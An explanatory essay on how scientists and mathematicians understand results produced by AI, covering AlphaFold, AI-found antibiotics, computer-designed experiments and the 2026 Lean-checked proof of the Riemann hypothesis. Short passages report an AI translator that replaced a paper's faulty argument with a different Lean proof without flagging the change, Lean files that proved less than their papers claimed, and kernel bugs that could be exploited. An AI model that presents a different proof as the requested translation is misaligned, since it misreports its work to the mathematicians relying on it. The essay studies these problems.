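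AlphaFold also predicts a protein's final shape without describing how the chain folds into it. A chain could take an astronomical number of shapes, yet a small protein reaches the right one very quickly, and *Partition Function Zeros and Heat Capacity Decomposition Reveal HP Protein Foldability* notes that a theory of folding from basic physical principles is still incomplete. AlphaFold builds its prediction in stages, which could in principle resemble the stages of real folding. *Unavailability of experimental 3D structural data on protein folding dynamics* describes a 2022 test of this idea by Carlos Outeiral and colleagues. They used the stages of several prediction programs to guess which of 170 previously studied proteins fold in one step and which fold through intermediate shapes. The programs did worse than a simple rule based on features such as chain length.

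AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind other molecules, which drug designers need to know. On one standard test set, it placed small molecules within 2 ångströms of their true position about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for the best earlier program. Physicists would explain these positions by forces, such as the attraction between opposite charges and the repulsion between atoms that get too close. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested whether AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs had learned about these forces. They altered proteins so that the bound molecule should no longer stay where it was.

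The researchers first tested a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. They replaced all eleven amino acids that touch the ATP, in three different ways, and used the programs to predict where the ATP would go. They also ran a separate simulation based on physical forces to estimate how often the ATP would stay bound.

| Change to the eleven amino acids | Where the four programs put the ATP | Time bound in the simulation |
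|---|---|---|
| None | In the pocket | 61% |
| Glycine, the smallest amino acid | In the pocket, in nearly the same position | 42% |
| Phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket | In or near the pocket, sometimes overlapping other atoms | 0% |
| Amino acids with opposite properties | In the pocket | 0% |

The glycine test is weaker evidence than it seems, because the simulation suggests that the ATP would often stay. The programs' errors in the other two tests are hard to excuse. The programs had been trained on this protein, but three of the four behaved in much the same way with a protein that was not in their training data. Masters and colleagues then made the same three kinds of change to a standard set of 285 complexes. For each kind of change, AlphaFold 3 left the molecule in the same place in more than half of the complexes that it had originally predicted correctly.

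They did find that the programs respond somewhat to physics. When they attached extra groups to a sugar so that it no longer fitted its pocket, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved it out. They suggest that the programs miss so much because a search for related proteins will probably return the same list after eleven changes, leaving much of the network's input the same. If so, the programs recognise a protein's family and put the molecule where that family usually holds it.

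Natural proteins rarely lose a whole binding pocket at once, so these tests go far beyond the programs' tested range, and failing them doesn't make ordinary predictions bad. Drug researchers who searched for new molecules with AlphaFold 2's structures found about as many good ones as they did with experimental structures, according to *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes*. The failures matter more to people who design new proteins or want to know whether a mutation will stop a drug from binding. *AlphaInterp* warns that if AlphaFold mainly matches patterns from its training, the many tools built on it may have the same limits.

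Researchers have also looked inside such programs. *Two Stages of Folding* (2026) compared three of them and found that the internal numbers from one could partly replace those in another and still change the predicted shape. The three therefore seem to have arrived at a similar method, though they also learned from much the same public structures. *Structure, Not Sequence* (October 2026) traced how one program, ESMFold, combines recognisable concepts, and found support in known biochemistry for about 73 per cent of the links between them. This shows that much of what the program does makes chemical sense, but not that it works from physical forces. The other 27 per cent of the links may be errors or chemistry that nobody has described.

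### Antibiotics

A drug found by machine learning raises two questions: why the model picked the molecule and why the molecule works. Chemists have made more progress on the second.

In 2020 Jonathan Stokes, James Collins and colleagues at MIT reported the antibiotic halicin. They had measured how well 2,335 compounds stopped the gut bacterium *E. coli* from growing, and trained a neural network to predict this from a molecule's structure. They then ran the network on about 6,000 compounds that other researchers had developed as possible drugs, and tested the 99 it ranked highest, 51 of which stopped the bacteria from growing. Halicin, once a candidate for treating diabetes, stood out because its structure was unlike that of any known antibiotic, and it cured infected mice.

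The ranking did not show how halicin kills bacteria, so the team investigated with standard methods. They exposed *E. coli* to halicin and recorded which genes became more or less active, and they used a dye that responds to the state of the cell membrane. A bacterium pumps protons out through its membrane and uses their flow back in to power much of its machinery. Halicin appears to dissipate the proton gradient that this pumping maintains.

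That may not be the whole explanation. *Safety and efficacy evaluation of halicin as an effective drug* describes bacteria that became resistant to halicin, though resistance was hard to produce. Their mutations affected how they make proteins, move substances across the membrane, and chemically alter a group of atoms that halicin shares with the older antibiotic metronidazole. Metronidazole works only after bacteria alter it, so the same may be partly true of halicin. The study also found that rats clear halicin from their blood too fast for it to treat infections throughout the body, and suggested using it for gut infections instead.

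Stokes's group found enterololin through laboratory screening, not AI, although it often appears in lists of antibiotics discovered by AI. *Leveraging the lipoprotein trafficking pathway for the development of novel antimicrobials* describes how the group tested about 11,000 molecules on bacteria and narrowed down the ones that worked. They wanted a drug against a strain of *E. coli* common in people with inflammatory bowel disease that would spare other gut bacteria.

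The team then gave enterololin and the proteins of *E. coli* to DiffDock, an AI program that predicts where a small molecule will attach. Within minutes it predicted that the drug attaches to LolCDE, a group of proteins that moves fatty proteins towards the bacterium's outer membrane. DiffDock placed only 38 per cent of molecules correctly in the comparison with AlphaFold 3, so this prediction was no more than a promising guess. The team checked it by breeding resistant bacteria, and found the mutations in the genes for LolCDE. Reducing the activity of those genes also changed how the bacteria responded to the drug.

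The evidence for the mechanism comes from the bacteria, so the mechanism can be understood even though the program that suggested it was opaque. Doctors cannot yet prescribe either drug.

### Experiments designed by computer

The physicist Mario Krenn has used computers to design experiments since 2014, when he was a doctoral student in Vienna. He could not work out how to put several photons into a complicated joint quantum state, so he wrote a program, Melvin, that combined crystals, mirrors and other parts at random, calculated what each arrangement would do, and kept the useful ones. Within hours it found an arrangement that worked. Krenn did not understand why it worked until he recognised part of it from a 1991 experiment.

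The trick uses two crystals, each of which can turn a photon of laser light into a pair of photons. If the crystals are lined up so that a pair from either one would leave along the same paths, there is no way to tell which crystal made it. The amplitudes for the two possibilities then add, as they do for an electron passing through two slits. Pairs appear four times as often as they would from one crystal if the amplitudes are equal, and never if they are opposite. After seeing this, Krenn and his colleagues developed it into a general method for designing experiments.

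A later program from Krenn's group found a way to entangle two photons that had never interacted, with fewer ingredients than the standard method of 1993. Krenn at first thought the design must be wrong. In 2024 physicists in Nanjing reported that they had built it and that it worked.

*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023) applied the approach to much larger machines. A gravitational wave very slightly stretches space in one direction while squeezing it in another. The American detector LIGO senses this by sending laser light along two 4-kilometre arms and comparing the light that returns. Krenn, the LIGO physicist Rana Adhikari and others simulated a large grid of possible parts and let a program adjust the power of the lasers and the position and reflectivity of each mirror. The program kept the changes that made the simulated detector more sensitive,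 and the team then removed the parts that made no difference. This left about fifty designs that beat the best human plan for a future detector in at least some range of frequencies.

The early designs looked like a mess, with none of the symmetry physicists expect. Adhikari told Quanta Magazine in 2025 that the team took months to understand one of them. That design sent the light round an extra 3-kilometre ring before it reached the sensor. The physicists eventually connected this with a way of reducing quantum noise that Russian theorists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in a detector. The design would have made LIGO 10 to 15 per cent more sensitive.

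These designs are much easier to explain than AlphaFold. Physicists know every equation in the simulation because they wrote them, and a design has few enough parts that they can remove one and see what happens. Nobody has yet built one of the detectors, which would be expensive, and a simulation can leave out something that matters in a real tunnel. Knowing why a design works also has a practical use, because it helps physicists judge which omissions would ruin it.

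### A network that predicts planets

In all these cases, researchers were looking for an explanation they did not have. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) instead studied planetary motion, which Kepler's laws predict and Newton's laws explain. They could therefore ask whether a network that predicts the motion of planets had also found Newton's law.

They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that a planet's path became a list of symbols. Then they trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the next symbol, much as a language model predicts the next word. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. Its average squared error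 one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that assumes each planet stays where it was.

In Newton's theory, a planet's motion depends only on its present state, meaning the masses, positions and velocities. The team made 100 small sets of examples in which the right answer was a simple function of the state. They trained a separate copy of the network further on each set and tested it on cases outside that set. A network that relied on the state would give similar answers for similar states, but these copies often gave different answers. They also often gave similar answers for different states.

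In a more direct test, the team gave the network the true gravitational force at 1 per cent of the points in the orbits of our own solar system and had it predict the rest. It did badly. A very simple control program, which was given the true states and averaged the two most similar known cases, did well, so the examples contained enough information.

Finally, they trained the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems, then used a program to search for a formula that fit its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of the network's predictions, and none was close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. The program recovered Newton's law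 all five times from the control's predictions.

This last test was arguably unfair, because the control had the masses while the network had only positions, and a small planet's orbit is practically the same whatever its mass. The team reduced the problem by giving the network two known forces from each solar system. The test on our own solar system avoids the problem entirely, because the team rescaled the forces so that each planet's largest was 1, which made its mass irrelevant. The network failed that test too, so the conclusion seems right for this network.

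Not every network fails this way. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the bins used to encode position. The network started training without the information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001, and it learned this only roughly. Its internal representation of a circular orbit was four fuzzy clouds. Because it couldn't measure distance well, it could hardly find a law that depends on distance.

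Liu and colleagues instead gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added small random errors during training so that it would learn to recover from its own mistakes. Then they varied how many past positions it could use. With the last 100, the network's internal numbers matched the size and shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly, and the force less well. With only the last two, they matched the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well. Two positions show where the planet is and how fast it is moving, which is enough to predict its motion with Newton's laws, but they are too few to determine an ellipse.

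The network that used the ellipse also forecast better, because a small error matters more when a forecast is based on two positions than when it is based on a hundred. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour Kepler's method over Newton's. Liu and colleagues got Newton's force by building in the assumption that only the immediate past matters. They recognised the force because they knew what to look for, and they note that in a field without a known law, another method would have to search the network for simple relations and write them out.

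## Machine proofs that are checked before they are understood

Tests on new data can show that a network usually predicts planets well, but not that it always will. A proof covers every case, and a computer can help produce one too long for anyone to read. Mathematicians first had to decide how to judge a famous proof of this kind in 1976.

### The four-colour theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie was colouring a map of the counties of England and noticed that four colours were enough to make every county differ from its neighbours, as Thomas recounts in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*. (Counties that meet only at a point don't count as neighbours.) He asked whether four colours are enough for every map.

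Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four colour theorem was wrong, but later proofs follow the same plan, which Gonthier sets out in *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem*. If some maps need five colours, mathematicians can choose one with as few regions as possible in which exactly three regions meet at every corner. By Euler's formula, the average number of sides per region is then 6 − 12/F, where F is the number of regions, including the outside. This is less than 6, so at least one region has five sides or fewer.

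- If a region has three sides, rub out one of them, so that the region merges with a neighbour. The new map is smaller, so four colours are enough for it. Now put the side back. The three neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves one for the region.
- If it has four sides, rub out two opposite ones, chosen so that the neighbours beyond them don't touch each other. Those two neighbours are now part of one region and get the same colour. When the sides go back, the four neighbours use at most three colours, and again one is free.
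- If it has five sides, the neighbours may use all four colours. Kempe tried to free one by swapping pairs of colours in parts of the map, but one swap can spoil the next.

Mathematicians took ten years to spot this mistake and almost a century to fix it. The correct proof uses groups of neighbouring regions instead of a single region. A group is reducible if an argument like Kempe's shows that it cannot occur in the smallest map that needs five colours. A list of groups is unavoidable if every such map must contain at least one of them. An unavoidable list made up entirely of reducible groups proves the theorem, because the smallest map that needs five colours would have to contain a group that it cannot contain.

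Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken found a list like this in 1976, with about 2,000 groups at first and 1,476 later. To show that a group is reducible, a computer goes through the ways of colouring the ring of regions around it. According to Gonthier's *Formal Proof*, this takes about 20 million cases for a ring of 14 regions, and the whole proof covered about a billion. Appel and Haken worked through about 10,000 more cases by hand to show that the list was unavoidable. *Intensive use of computing resources for dominations in grids* (2020) reports that Haken's daughter, Dorothea Blostein, helped with the hand checking.

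Many mathematicians disliked the proof. Some had expected such a simple statement to have a simple proof that would show why it was true, and instead they got programs in a low-level computer language. Others doubted that the proof was correct, because programmers make mistakes and readers had already found several small errors in the part done by hand. Running the program again would not help much, as Gonthier points out, because a programming mistake gives the same wrong answer every time.

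In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas found a shorter list of 633 groups and cleared up most of the doubts about whether the four color theorem was true. Georges Gonthier dealt with the rest in 2005, when he finished a formal proof in the proof assistant Coq. He proved that a certain program is correct, meaning that any group it reports as reducible really is, and then had Coq run the program on each group instead of writing out the billion cases.

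The second doubt is therefore gone, but the first complaint still stands. *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009) gave another proof by the same general method, with 2,822 groups. Thomas wrote that the theorem was "not yet fully understood", although he had helped to find one of its proofs. Gonthier found that writing out every step forced him to look for simplifications, which gave him a better idea of why the proof works, but nobody can say why four colours are enough without going through a long list of cases.

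### How a proof assistant checks a proof

Gonthier's formal proof of the four-colour theorem has about 60,000 lines. To be sure that it proves the theorem, a person has to read only about 230 of them, which define real numbers, maps, regions and neighbours. Coq checks the rest.

Lean works in much the same way. Everything in it carries a label, called a type. The number 6 has the type "natural number", and a proof has as its type the statement that it proves. Suppose that a file already contains these two items:

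- t, a proof that for every natural number n, if n is even then n² is even
- h, a proof that 6 is even

Writing "t 6 h" applies the general theorem t to the number 6. The kernel, the small program that checks proofs, determines that t 6 requires a proof that 6 is even. It confirms that h has this type and gives the whole expression the type "6² is even". If h were a proof that 7 is odd, the kernel would reject the line because the types would not match. Every formal proof reduces to steps about as simple as this, and the kernel can check them without understanding the argument.

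Hardly anyone writes out every small step of a formal proof by hand. Mathematicians use commands that search for the small steps, and AI models now write whole files. They can also build on Mathlib, a shared library for Lean. According to Hales (2026), *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, it contains nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines of code. Thomas Hales's team took about 20 person-years to formalise his theorem on the densest way to stack spheres. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines of code.

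The kernel itself can have bugs. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), describes one that let the kernel accept an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Ramana Kumar published the disproof, made with the help of AI, on 25 July 2026. It relied on a gap in how the kernel handled one kind of definition. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan used the same gap to get a proof of a plain falsehood, and the developers had a fix within an hour of the report.

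A week-old version of nanoda, an independently written kernel, had also accepted the false disproof because of an unrelated bug that its developers had since fixed. So a false theorem could get past both kernels only by using two different bugs. This is a good reason to check important proofs with several up-to-date kernels, and Lean now comes with four extra ones. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, the AI model Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner. Con-leche has a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, as long as ordinary set theory contains no contradiction. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, adds that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

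### Buzzard's four questions

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, set out what to ask when someone announces that Lean has checked a theorem. His post, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), appeared eight days before the Riemann proof. The questions matter most when an AI wrote the code:

1. Does the formal statement mean the same as the theorem in words?
2. Does the code compile, so that Lean can process all of it without errors?
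3. Does the code prove that statement, rather than one that only looks the same, perhaps because someone has changed a definition?
4. Does the proof depend on a bug in the kernel?

Programs can answer the last three questions, but a person has to answer the first. Buzzard's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that if n is 3 or more, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. He wrote two lines of Lean that compile and seem to express this. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false.

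A formal statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous than one that is accidentally false, because nobody will manage to prove the false one. Suppose a slip restricted Fermat's Last Theorem to odd values of a, b and c. Then aⁿ + bⁿ would always be even and cⁿ always odd, so the two could never be equal. Lean would correctly accept a proof of a few lines, but the theorem it proved would be trivial.

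Sometimes even the statement of a theorem is hard to read. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups, including the Monster. The statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thought the best evidence that the statement was correct was that Axiom's code proves it. A mistake in one of the definitions would probably have made the statement false, and so impossible to prove.

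### Navier–Stokes and the October results

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's proof, which came with Lean code, shows that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers, with "OpenAI" as the only author. Its models had worked for an average of three hours on each result, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Quanta Magazine counted 377 results, most of them from a single prompt, according to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026).

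Buzzard found that 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper, for example, has a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean file proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw that a paper came "with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proved its main theorem. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error, the kind of mistake Lean would have caught.

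### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function. For any number s greater than 1, its value is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians have a standard way to extend the Riemann zeta function to all complex numbers a + bi, where i² = −1, except the number 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Bernhard Riemann conjectured that a = 1/2 at all of those other points.

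These points determine how regularly the prime numbers occur. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard smooth formula gives about 78,628, or 130 too many. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the hypothesis is true, the error for any x from 2,657 upwards is less than √x × ln x / (8π). For a million, that limit is about 550. Nobody could rely on this limit for numbers of every size until someone proved the hypothesis.

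Levent Alpöge released his proof on 20 November 2026 as Lean code, with a four-page note and no paper. He explained in the note that the method descends from one Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler relative of the hypothesis. Alpöge had combined two ideas in a small test problem and steered Claude towards the corresponding case of the real one. He wrote that Claude then "far outpaced" him. He had little command of one of the main fields the proof draws on, and he warned that parts of his timeline paraphrased a summary by Claude that might make no sense.

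He also wrote that a version in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, so he had decided not to post it. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he called that figure a "joke" the following Monday and that the real length was about 60,000 pages. Someone who read 50 pages a day would need more than three years to finish it.

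Other people began to check the code the same day. The Lean community blog went through Buzzard's questions one by one:

| Question | What the checkers found |
|---|---|
| Does the statement match? | It is the definition of the hypothesis in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors. |
| Does it prove that statement? | Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that uses only Mathlib. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is the same. |
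| Does it exploit a kernel bug? | Lean's own kernel and several independent ones accepted the proof, including con-leche. |

The answer to the first question is especially strong here because people wrote the formal statement before there was any proof to fit it to. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced it. The statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s (the a in a + bi) is 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1 in ordinary mathematics, but a function in Lean must return something for every input, so the statement excludes 1. An expert who knows Mathlib's definition of the zeta function can check all this in a few minutes.

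Two mathematicians published detailed records of their checks. One of them, Andrew Sutherland (2026), reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files had compiled by the afternoon of 20 November. That evening, the checker nanoda accepted the full proof after 28 minutes on a large computer, and con-leche accepted it in just over three minutes. Older versions of two checkers could not process one construction in the proof and gave no verdict, but a newer version of con-leche could process it.

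In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports his own checks of the proof, which he ran at the University of Waterloo and finished on 21 November. He compiled every file, passed every file through Lean's kernel again, and had nanoda check the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the result depends on. He also listed the axioms, which are the statements the proof assumes. Anyone can add an axiom in Lean, even the Riemann hypothesis itself, but the list contained only Lean's three standard ones. He found no errors.

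The Riemann hypothesis is therefore proved, and so is the same statement for the Dirichlet L-functions, a related family that helps mathematicians study, for instance, the primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Five days later Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a shorter proof of the same theorems, about 76,000 lines long, which also passed Rubinstein's checks.

On the day Alpöge released his code, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted another proposed proof, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The draft was readable, but it was still slow for people to check. Torres reports that one specialist had been reading it for months. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours of its release.

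### What a check certifies

When kernels accept the Riemann proof, they certify that the formal statement follows from Lean's rules and its three axioms. To conclude that the hypothesis is true, one must also assume that the definitions mean what mathematicians think they mean, that at least one of the kernels worked correctly on the computer that ran it, and that Lean's rules don't contain a contradiction. These assumptions are much safer than trusting Alpöge or Claude, and safer than trusting one referee to have followed a thousand pages.

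A machine check shows only that the formal statement has been proved. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean cannot verify whether that statement is the intended one. It also advises users to check unreviewed AI-written proofs as strictly as proofs designed to mislead.

A check also leaves out nearly everything else that mathematicians want from a proof. The kernel gives the same result for a brilliant argument and a clumsy one. It doesn't show which of the 1.5 million definitions and theorems contain the new ideas, and Alpöge bet that most of the proof would turn out to be unnecessary. The check also doesn't show whether the method would work on other problems, so a mathematician who has only the certificate can use the theorem but cannot adapt its proof.

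Proofs and Prompts argues that believing a theorem because Lean accepted it is basically an appeal to authority. It borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis. Someone who hears that a straight line can cross a circle at most twice might try to picture a line that crosses it three times, fail, and become convinced by the failure. A certificate from Lean gives the same conclusion without that experience.

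The comparison with authority seems partly unfair. A student can't rerun her professor's judgement, but anyone with Lean and about 100 gigabytes of memory can rerun the check on Sutherland's files, using a choice of kernels written by different people. The rest of the argument is stronger. Like the farmer who reads that there will be fog, a person with a certificate has excellent grounds for a belief but no idea why it is true.

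### When the written proof is a different proof

OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes result as a written paper with a Lean proof beside it. It would be natural to assume that the Lean check also covers the argument in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that it does not, and start with a school-level example. Let

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

Researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a bad proof that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is −1 or more, and asked it to translate the argument into Lean. The proof factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and states that both factors are never negative. The factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 while p(0) = 1. The second step is also wrong, because x − 1 is negative whenever x is less than 1. The model produced a proof that Lean accepted, using the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x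 − 1)², which makes the claim obvious.

The theorem was true and the Lean proof was correct, but the written proof was wrong. This can easily happen when an AI translates a paper into Lean, because it keeps revising its code until Lean accepts a proof of the final theorem. Lean never compares the code with the paper. If a step in the paper fails, the AI is likely to look for another way to prove the theorem.

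Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its code. At one point the paper uses four derivatives of one function to limit the size of another, while the nearest theorem in the code needs five and so proves a weaker claim. At another point the paper uses a single quantity to limit a term involving the pressure. The code also uses a second quantity and reaches its limit by a different argument, and the paper's limit does not follow from the code's.

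They do not claim that the paper is wrong, and the mismatches cast no doubt on the theorem. But a mathematician who uses the paper's four-step estimate elsewhere relies on a claim that the Lean check did not cover. The mismatches also affect anyone who reads the paper to learn why the theorem is true, because Lean has not checked the argument behind the paper's explanation.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, which no program can do for every case. Their claim covers all possible texts and doesn't rule out a careful translation of a particular one, so it seems less worrying than it sounds. Gonthier's formal proof, for example, followed the four-colour proof of the 1990s very closely. But he had set out to formalise that argument, whereas an AI that only has to satisfy Lean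 doesn't have to follow an existing one.

Torres points out that the Riemann proof at first avoided the problem of code not matching a written proof, because there was no written proof. Anyone who now writes an explanation will have to show that it matches the code.

### Tao's ordering

On 20 November, the mathematician Terence Tao listed three results "in decreasing order of how 'digested' the results currently are" in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026). Digestion means turning a correct but unreadable result into something people understand. Alpöge contributed to all three results, and each relied heavily on AI and came with a formal proof in Lean.

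| Result | What people could read on 20 November |
|---|---|
| Blow-up for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction, with no outside force | A proof written for people |
| Blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations, with no outside force | A paper whose general strategy is clear, but which still needs proper writing up |
| The Riemann hypothesis and its extension to Dirichlet L-functions | Lean code only |

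Specialists had expected the strategy used for Navier–Stokes. A computer first finds an approximate solution in which the flow repeats its pattern on smaller and smaller scales, and a proof then shows that an exact solution lies close by. Experts could therefore relate the result to what they already knew, even before anyone had written it up well. On a first look, the Riemann proof seemed to use the full power of modern work in several large areas of number theory. Tao expected mathematicians to need some time to digest it, though he added that in this case they at least had a human author to talk to.

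## How a machine result is turned into a human explanation

Tao put the Riemann proof last in his ordering because people had only code to read. Some of them started working on the code the same day. Within two weeks they could outline the argument and say where it is difficult, though they still seem to lack a readable account of its hardest step.

### What the Riemann proof does

If the zeta function had a zero with a > 1/2, a certain weighted sum over the primes would rise far above √x again and again as x grows. The hard part of the proof is constructing a combination of such sums that stays below roughly √x throughout long stretches of numbers, which can start as far out as one likes. Both can't be true, so no zero has a > 1/2. A symmetry of the zeta function pairs each zero on one side of 1/2 with a zero on the other, so none of the zeros in question has a < 1/2 either.

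The first of those sentences is the easiest to explain. Each zero adds a wave to the sum, and the wave's height grows like x to the power a. When x is a trillion, x to the power 1/2 is a million and x to the power 0.6 is about 16 million, so the wave from a zero at 0.6 would eventually outgrow the limit. An upper limit is enough because a wave goes up as well as down. The wave also repeats each time x grows by a fixed factor. The stretches run from some number Y to Y to the power 3/2 (from 10,000 to a million, say), so the later ones have room for many repetitions. There are infinitely many zeros and their waves might cancel, so the proof uses a standard tool, the Mellin transform, to pick out a single one.

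The upper limit is much harder to explain. Alpöge started from Stepanov's argument for the simpler relative of the hypothesis, which uses functions that are zero several times over at one point, as (x − 1)³ is at 1. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this. As a substitute, Claude proposed a chain of about √x "theta lifts", each of which turns one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge expected the chain's length to astonish other mathematicians. Knowing the length doesn't help an outsider understand why the chain gives the limit, and so far few specialists could explain it either.

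### The first two weeks

Brian Conrad of Stanford told the *New York Times* that releasing a proof one did not fully understand was "frankly completely outrageous". The number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage, disagreed. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), he asked whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash. He thought Conrad's view came from a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it, and he ended the post with "Now the work on RH can begin." Calegari also compared Alpöge to someone who finds a book in a vast library and takes it off the shelf, though he later agreed with a critic that this made Alpöge sound too passive.

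Some of this work had already begun. Bartosz Naskręcki's *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) records the state of the checks late on 20 November. It divides the proof into 14 components and links 107 definitions and theorems to their exact places in the code. It also isolates the upper limit, which Naskręcki calls the window estimate. A separate check in Lean confirmed that if the estimate holds, the Riemann hypothesis follows. So readers knew on the first day which part of the proof they already had the mathematics to understand.

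Rubinstein, who was also checking the code, posted a 164-page guide on 21 November and a 265-page version the next day. He wrote it with three AI systems, Claude, Codex and Gemini. The guide covers only the zeta function and is meant to use the language of classical number theory. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, and two further estimates that it proves from published theorems. It then reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses. It proves none of these outright, but it works through the simplest case in full and lists the published results on which the Lean code relies.

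A reader can now take any of the thirteen unproved hypotheses and look for its proof in the code. Spelling out a missing step can also show that no one has proved it. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes such a case. Hiroki Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, believed he had proved that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A journal's reviewer suggested that he write the proof in Lean. At the last step, he had to state as a separate claim something his manuscript had passed over, and he saw that he had no proof of it. In the Riemann case, the missing steps are known to be provable because the code proves them.

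Other people tidied the code. *Pruned or Rewritten?* (2026), which compares three versions of it, lists a proposal of 22 November that removed 101,512 files, about two-thirds of the total, by dropping thin wrappers and merging small files. This made the code easier to handle but did not make the argument easier to follow.

Sernau's version of 25 November changed much more. He worked with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, and described the result as a rewriting of Alpöge's proof. According to Fukui, the compact edition has 112,827 lines, of which about 76,000 are code, so it is about 150 times shorter than the original. The compact edition is about 3 per cent of the size of Mathlib. It showed that most of the original was unnecessary, as Alpöge had bet, and a patient specialist could conceivably read all that remains. But it is still Lean code, which records which step follows from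 which but not what any step is for.

On 28 November, the AI model Claude Fable 5.2 wrote Casey Dunn of Yale an interactive introduction for general readers. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) starts with the sum that defines the zeta function and shows why it is connected to primes. Every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way, so the sum is also a product with one factor for each prime. Seven of the eight chapters cover the hypothesis, the mathematics behind it and its consequences, and one covers the proof.

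On 1 December Jack Thorne lectured about the proof in Cambridge. He works on Galois representations, one of the subjects it draws on. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, published on 4 December, describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into the main lecture theatre. Unlike a file of code, a lecture lets people question a specialist, but it doesn't give them a proof they can check line by line.

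The next day Olga Holtz posted *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), which builds on the work of Alpöge, Sernau and Rubinstein. It gives a short derivation of the hypothesis from an average that uses only the fourth powers (1, 16, 81, 256 and so on). The sum she averages runs over "inert" primes, which stay prime in a larger number system. Among the numbers a + bi, for example, 3 stays prime but 5 splits into (2 + i)(2 − i). She shows that using only fourth powers loses none of the waves that matter. She also restates the remaining arithmetic estimate more simply, on a single space, but says she does not derive the bound it needs.

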